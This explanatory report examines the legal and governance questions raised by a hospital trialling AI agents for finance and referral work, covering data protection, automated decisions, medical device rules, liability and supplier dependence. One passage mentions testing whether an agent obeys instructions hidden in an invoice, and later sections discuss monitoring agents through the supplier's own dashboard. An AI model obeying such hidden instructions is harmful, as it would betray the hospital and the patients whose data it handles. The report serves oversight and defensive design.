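The strongest public evidence of contact between the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the hospital is a data protection audit, which the ICO carried out with the hospital's consent. The ICO's notice of the audit, *Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), is dated 24 April and contains no findings. The audit probably had nothing to do with AI agents, because it came before the programme's likely start in August. The ICO published the same kind of notice for three other children's hospitals that year: *Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* (2026) in January, *Sheffield Children's NHS Foundation Trust* (2026) in February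 and *Evelina London Children's Hospital (Guys and St Thomas)* (2026) on 15 April.

GOSH may also be getting advice from the ICO, which has encouraged organisations developing agents in the public interest to consider its Regulatory Sandbox, a scheme in which its staff advise on a product during development. *An AI Strategy for Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children* (Taylor and Coker, 2025) lists early consultation with regulators, including the ICO, among the hospital's plans. Advice from the ICO does not amount to approval, and the ICO could still investigate a project it had advised on. GOSH should say what form any work with the ICO takes, because many parents will assume that the regulator has checked the agents.

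The ICO is still working out its own position. In January 2026 it became the first data protection regulator to publish a report on agentic AI, though the report isn't formal guidance, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. A main finding is that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. The ICO warns against agents that have no clear purpose, can reach databases they don't need, or run without a way to monitor or stop them. Hyland's ambition to have AI tools work across the whole hospital fits this advice well enough if it means many agents, each with a narrow job and its own permissions, but badly if it means one agent with wide access.

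In October the ICO asked for evidence on agents, including their security, their logs and who counts as the data controller. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the answers will feed into a statutory code. The deadline fell four days before GOSH announced its programme. A week before the deadline, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. GOSH is therefore designing its governance before the ICO has finished the guidance, and may have to change that governance partway through the trial.

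### Who answers for the data

Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. GOSH decides what the agents are for and which records they read, so it is almost certainly the controller. Hyland, which supplies the platform, is probably its processor. AWS provides that platform's infrastructure, which would make it a processor working for Hyland. If GOSH uses Amazon Bedrock through its own account, AWS also processes data directly for the hospital.

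A company's role depends on what it does with the data. If Hyland used the hospital's documents to improve products for other customers, it would become a controller for that use because it would be pursuing its own purpose. The contract should forbid this, or at least require Hyland to ask first. It should also name every company that can see the data, including the maker of any AI model.

The law firm Burges Salmon points out that an agent can't be a controller because it isn't a legal person. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Heaton also reports that ten AI developers, including Amazon, have changed their practices or promised to after the ICO examined them. These changes and promises cover how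 the companies explain their use of personal data to train models and how people can exercise their rights. They don't settle what AWS may do with GOSH's documents.

It is hard to work out who is responsible for the data. The ICO audited companies that supply software to schools and found that many didn't fully understand how children's data moved through their products or who was responsible for it, DIGIT reported. The ICO made 596 recommendations, and the companies accepted 98% of them. GOSH has far more expertise than a typical school, but data is harder to trace when an agent uses several services. The hospital could trace it by sending one made-up invoice through the whole system and listing every company whose computers held a copy.

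Any organisation with access to NHS patient data must also publish an assessment of its own data security. GOSH reported meeting the standards for 2024–25, according to the Data Security and Protection Toolkit's *Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children NHS Foundation Trust*. Meeting them is a useful minimum, but this assessment predates the programme.

In the AI strategy, Taylor and Coker write, "We will never permit the removal or transfer of identifiable patient data." Read literally, this promise would stop agents from handling patients' records on Hyland's cloud platform. But the same strategy plans to use a cloud platform from Epic, so the promise presumably means that the data must stay under the hospital's control. The hospital should explain to families what it means.

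### Children's data in the finance office

Even supplier reconciliation could involve patient data, because some invoices may name patients. An interpreter could bill for two hours with a named family at the cancer clinic, and a company that delivers tube feeds could list each child's address. Both invoices would reveal something about a child's health. The law treats health information as special category data and protects it more strictly than other personal data. The ICO lists the unintended use of such data among the risks from agents.

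GOSH can check how often invoices contain patient details before the agents read any. Suppose a clerk finds such details in 10 of 500 recent invoices, and the hospital receives 50,000 invoices a year. The agents would then read about 1,000 invoices with patient details each year. Most would probably come from a few kinds of supplier, so the hospital could leave those suppliers out of the trial or have software black out the names first.

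The results would go in a data protection impact assessment, which an organisation must complete before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment sets out how the organisation plans to use the data, why it needs each kind, the risks and the safeguards. GOSH might not strictly need one for statements from large companies, but it would for an agent that read children's records, because that combines new technology with sensitive data about people who can't easily protect themselves.

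If a high risk remained despite the safeguards, the hospital would have to consult the ICO before starting. The ICO has eight weeks to reply and can take another six, so the consultation could delay a clinical agent by more than three months, with roughly eleven months left in the programme.

Patients' information is subject to a common law duty of confidentiality as well as data protection law. Hospitals normally rely on implied consent to share information among the people caring for a patient. Testing an accounts agent isn't care, and running a clinical agent over thousands of old records may not be either. The AI strategy calls for evaluation with simulated patient data, which avoids the problem, though simulated records tend to be tidier than real ones.

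Children hold the rights over their own data. Parents usually exercise these rights for a young child, but a teenager who understands what is involved can ask what an agent did with their record. The hospital would have to explain it in words a 13-year-old could follow.

Some people affected by the agents are neither patients nor staff. The *GOSH Privacy Notice* covers patients, families and others who may use Great Ormond Street Hospital's services, and a separate notice covers staff. A self-employed interpreter who sends an invoice doesn't obviously fit either, so GOSH should check that a notice tells such suppliers about the agents.

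### Decisions without a person

Separate rules apply when software makes an important decision about a person on its own. Until this year, the law banned such decisions, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has allowed many of them, with safeguards, since the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026.

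Under the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the rules cover a decision only if it is made without meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The organisation must then give the person affected information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

The parallel run avoids these rules because no decision is based on the agent's answer. The rules would rarely matter afterwards if the agents only settled accounts with companies, since data protection law protects individuals. But if an agent alone refused to pay a self-employed interpreter's £600 invoice, the interpreter might well have a right to challenge the refusal.

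According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the law is stricter when the decision uses special category data. The hospital would then need explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority that meets further conditions. An agent that rejected a child's referral by itself would have to meet this standard, and GOSH seems to have little reason to attempt that.

The alternative is to have a member of staff approve each decision, but this works only if they properly consider each one. Someone who approves 200 decisions an hour has little involvement in any of them. If staff approved 19 out of 20 errors planted to test them, the hospital would struggle to argue that a person had made the decisions.

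### When an agent becomes a medical device

In UK law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. An agent that matches invoices has no such purpose.

The line is harder to draw for referrals. An agent that reads "please see in neurology" and sends the letter to neurology is doing clerical work. If the letter names no department and the agent chooses one from the child's symptoms, or if it moves the child up the queue because the symptoms look urgent, the agent is probably a medical device, even though staff might see the same screen in both cases.

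GOSH's strategy doesn't clearly distinguish AI that is a medical device from AI that isn't. Taylor and Coker say the hospital will classify all AI used in clinical settings as medical devices, which goes further than the law because it would include software that books clinic rooms. They also treat chatbots "for FAQs and triage" as a single project and score it 31 out of 35, above AI for reading scans at 29. The hospital should assess FAQ and triage chatbots separately, because a chatbot that tells parents whether a fever needs urgent care is probably a medical device, while one that tells them where to park isn't.

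The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI devices under the same 2002 regulations as other medical devices. The maker must show that a device is safe and works as intended, then monitor it in use and report serious incidents. For higher-risk devices, an outside body must also check the evidence. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The requirements may therefore change before GOSH tries an agent in clinical work.

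These regulations suit products that stay the same. Replacing the AI model in a medical device could be a significant change that needs new evidence, so a clinical agent would lose much of the flexibility that makes Bedrock attractive.

Hyland and GOSH are building the platform together, so they would also have to settle which of them is the manufacturer. Britain has applied lighter rules to devices that a hospital makes only for its own patients than to products that a company sells. Hyland calls the project a blueprint for other hospitals, so the company would probably have to take on the manufacturer's duties.

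### NHS safety standards and a gap in the guidance

Software can put patients at risk even if it isn't a medical device, and the NHS has two clinical safety standards to deal with this. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. The maker and the organisation must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a list of hazards, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so the details may change.

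A referral agent would need safety rules to limit the harm from its mistakes. If it handled 1,000 referrals a month and sent 1 in 200 to the wrong department, it would make 5 mistakes a month. If the receiving departments noticed 4 of them the same day, one letter a month would wait in the wrong queue, or 12 a year. If one referral in ten were urgent, about 1.2 of those 12 letters would be urgent. A fixed rule that also sent every letter marked urgent to a clerk might catch nine in ten of these, leaving about one urgent letter in the wrong queue every eight years.

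These figures are invented, but the safety officers would have to produce real ones and decide whether the result was acceptable. They would also need to know how often clerks misroute letters now. If clerks do it twice as often as the agent, refusing to use the agent could be more dangerous than using it.

The standards don't normally cover a finance system, even though a dispute with a sole supplier could affect patients. The hospital could ask a clinical safety officer to review the list of suppliers and mark those whose accounts must always go to a clerk.

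Under GOSH's AI strategy, an ethics committee will oversee all AI projects, and clinical scientists will test AI before, during and after its introduction. In clinical settings, the patient's notes must show what the AI originally produced and how staff changed it. This record would be useful if something went wrong.

NHS England doesn't appear to have published guidance specifically on AI agents. It does have guidance on AI scribes, which Great Ormond Street Hospital says drew on its trial. In October 2025, NHS England was also preparing a register on which scribe suppliers certify their own compliance, according to a Digital Health story listed by Mediformatica. Neither is much help with an agent that changes a ledger or books an appointment. Guidance on scribes can rely on a clinician reading each draft, but agents are meant to work without someone watching every step.

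### A wrong payment

Suppose that in 2028, after the parallel run has ended, an agent flags a £1,400 invoice as missing from the ledger and recommends that a clerk approve payment. The hospital has already paid the invoice under a slightly different number. The clerk approves the payment, and the hospital pays it a second time.

If the hospital makes a mistaken payment on an agent's recommendation, the payee should return the money, because it has no right to keep it. If the payee has gone out of business, the hospital bears the loss first. The hospital can't tell its auditors that the agent was responsible, because the chief executive is personally answerable to Parliament for how the hospital uses public money, even when software recommends a payment.

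Hyland might owe the hospital compensation, depending on the contract and the cause. GOSH has a reasonable claim if the platform was supposed to recognise both versions of the invoice number and failed to, but not if GOSH's own team had switched off the duplicate check to reduce false alarms. Software contracts also commonly cap what a supplier has to pay. The hospital is unlikely to go to court over £1,400, but if the same fault had caused 200 payments of that size, the loss would be £280,000. The hospital must therefore be able to search its audit logs for every case with the same cause.

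Whether the clerk is to blame depends on what the screen showed and how quickly the clerk was expected to work. A clerk who saw both payments side by side and approved the second was careless. But if the screen showed only the agent's confident summary, and managers expected forty approvals an hour, the clerk worked as the system was designed. Disciplining that clerk would be unfair and would teach other clerks to keep quiet about mistakes.

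### A misrouted referral

Suppose a district hospital writes to GOSH about a three-year-old with new seizures. The letter is poorly scanned, the agent reads "neurology" as "urology", and a clerk approves the routing without opening the letter. The child waits five weeks before somebody notices the mistake.

GOSH owes the child a duty of care and would be accountable for the delay. Families who sue over NHS hospital care normally sue the trust, not the member of staff, and the NHS has a shared insurance scheme for such claims. The family would have to prove that the hospital was negligent and that the delay harmed the child. If the harm was serious enough, the hospital would also have a legal duty to tell the family what had happened and apologise, whether or not they sued.

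Hyland's responsibility would depend partly on the safety case. If the company had listed poor scans as a hazard and told GOSH to send them to a person, the hospital would have to explain why it hadn't. If Hyland had never considered the problem, the company would find it much harder to defend itself. AWS and the maker of the AI model are less directly involved, since neither decided to use the model for children's referrals.

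A clerk isn't a registered professional, so the clerk would answer only to the employer. A doctor who approved the same routing might also have to answer to the General Medical Council. That is a reason to be careful about asking doctors to sign off large numbers of an agent's decisions. A doctor's approval would look more authoritative, but the doctor might have no more time than the clerk to read the letter.

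If the agent had sent the letter outside the hospital, for example to another child's family, it would also have caused a personal data breach. GOSH would then have had to tell the ICO within 72 hours of finding out, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### What the audit log must contain

In both cases, the log has to show what each party knew and did.

| Entry | Wrong payment | Misrouted referral |
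|---|---|---|
| What the agent read | The statement, the ledger entries and the searches it ran | The letter, and any words it couldn't read clearly |
| Settings at the time | AI model, duplicate check, payment limit | AI model, routing rules, treatment of poor scans |
| What the approver saw | Whether the earlier payment was on the screen | Whether the clerk opened the letter |
| What happened next | When the money left and whether it came back | How long the letter waited and who moved it |

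Hospitals could easily forget to record what the approver saw on screen, because ordinary logs show only who clicked and when. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether a mistake was due to a careless clerk or a badly designed screen. But recording how long each clerk looks at each case also monitors staff. GOSH should tell the finance team what it records and promise not to rank staff by those times.

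The referral log has to be kept much longer than the payment log. Legal claims over money commonly have a six-year limit, but a child can usually sue until the age of 21, so the family of the three-year-old could bring a claim 18 years later. OnBase's 12-month minimum for system logs would be far too short.

If the log contains full copies of every letter, it becomes a second set of patient records, which an attacker could steal and the hospital has to protect for as long as it keeps the log. It would be safer to store a link to each letter and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Investigators could then confirm which version the agent had read without the hospital keeping another copy.

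### TrustX and the idea of a badge

TrustX Health, which launched at the University of Cambridge on 9 December 2025, aims to verify AI agents across the NHS and social care. The Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025) lists the founding partners as a Cambridge research laboratory, the think tank The King's Fund, the non-profit Responsible AI Institute and a health innovation network in south-east England. CHIA, the Cambridge centre that includes the laboratory, also lists NHS England South East as a partner.

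TrustX plans to score agents on how they behave in real-world situations and give a badge to those it verifies. It would keep monitoring them, and each badge would need renewing. Like GOSH, TrustX is starting with non-clinical work, and at its launch it was already working with Sussex Partnership, a mental health trust.

A badge could save hospitals a lot of repeated work. For instance, testing whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice is much the same at any hospital, and one specialist team could do it better than 200 finance departments. But TrustX can't test how an agent copes with a particular hospital's suppliers, permissions and out-of-date procedures. Only something like GOSH's parallel run can do that, so a hospital would ideally want both the badge and a parallel run.

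If the score were a single number, it could hide serious weaknesses. Suppose one agent finds 99% of discrepancies and resists 81% of attacks, while another finds 83% and resists 97%. A simple average gives both a score of 90, though the first is easy to attack and the second misses about one discrepancy in six. TrustX should publish the component scores as well as the total, and tie each badge to a particular version of the agent.

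Companies that sell health AI are helping to design TrustX. They include TORTUS, which supplies GOSH's AI scribe, and Newton's Tree, whose monitoring platform Taylor and Coker name in the hospital's strategy. It makes sense to consult these companies because they know how AI fails in real hospitals, but they shouldn't set the pass mark for their own products. Even with this conflict of interest, outside verification would be a stronger check than a register on which suppliers certify themselves.

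### Depending on one supplier

Hyland supplies GOSH with OnBase, the agents' platform and the Control Tower, and has also built it a system called Mind Palace for clinical guidelines and procedures. Each additional system makes it more expensive for the hospital to switch suppliers. If the finance team has got used to the agents and no other supplier can run them, the hospital will be in a weak position to negotiate when the AWS credits run out.

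The NHS already faces a much bigger argument about its dependence on a technology company. Palantir's Federated Data Platform, provided under a deal worth around $440 million, is supposed to improve coordination between hospitals and help manage appointments, according to AFP's *UK fears grow over AI giant Palantir's health service deal* (2026). GOSH's programme is tiny by comparison and much easier to stop, but the hospital would still do best to arrange a way out before it relies on the product.

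The hospital takes a more unusual risk by using Hyland's software both to run the agents and to oversee them. If a fault in Hyland's platform stopped an agent's action from appearing on the Control Tower dashboard, the hospital might never know. Hyland would also have a commercial reason to make the dashboard look reassuring, even if it never hid anything.

However, a shared platform is probably safer than separate systems for a hospital starting out with agents, because the hospital can apply the same rules to every agent and staff can check them all in one place. If GOSH bought five agents from five companies, it would have five kinds of log, five lists of permissions and five ways to stop an agent. A manager who urgently needed to know which agents could read patients' records might have to ring all five companies.

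One mistake in the shared settings could affect every agent at once. Uniform oversight also doesn't address price or faults in the oversight tool itself. The choice of AI models on Bedrock helps only a little, because the hospital could change the model but would still need Hyland's platform to run it.

GOSH could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by holding its own records, rules and test cases. The ledger already records every change independently of the Control Tower, so a mismatch between the two would show that something is wrong. The hospital should also receive a daily copy of the agents' logs in a format that other software can read, and own the routing rules, payment limits and test cases. Before the programme ends, it could give 200 saved statements to a rival's agent and measure how long it takes to get useful results. GOSH should know the answer before it signs the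 next contract, because dependence on Hyland is a minor worry if this takes two weeks but a serious one if it takes nine months.
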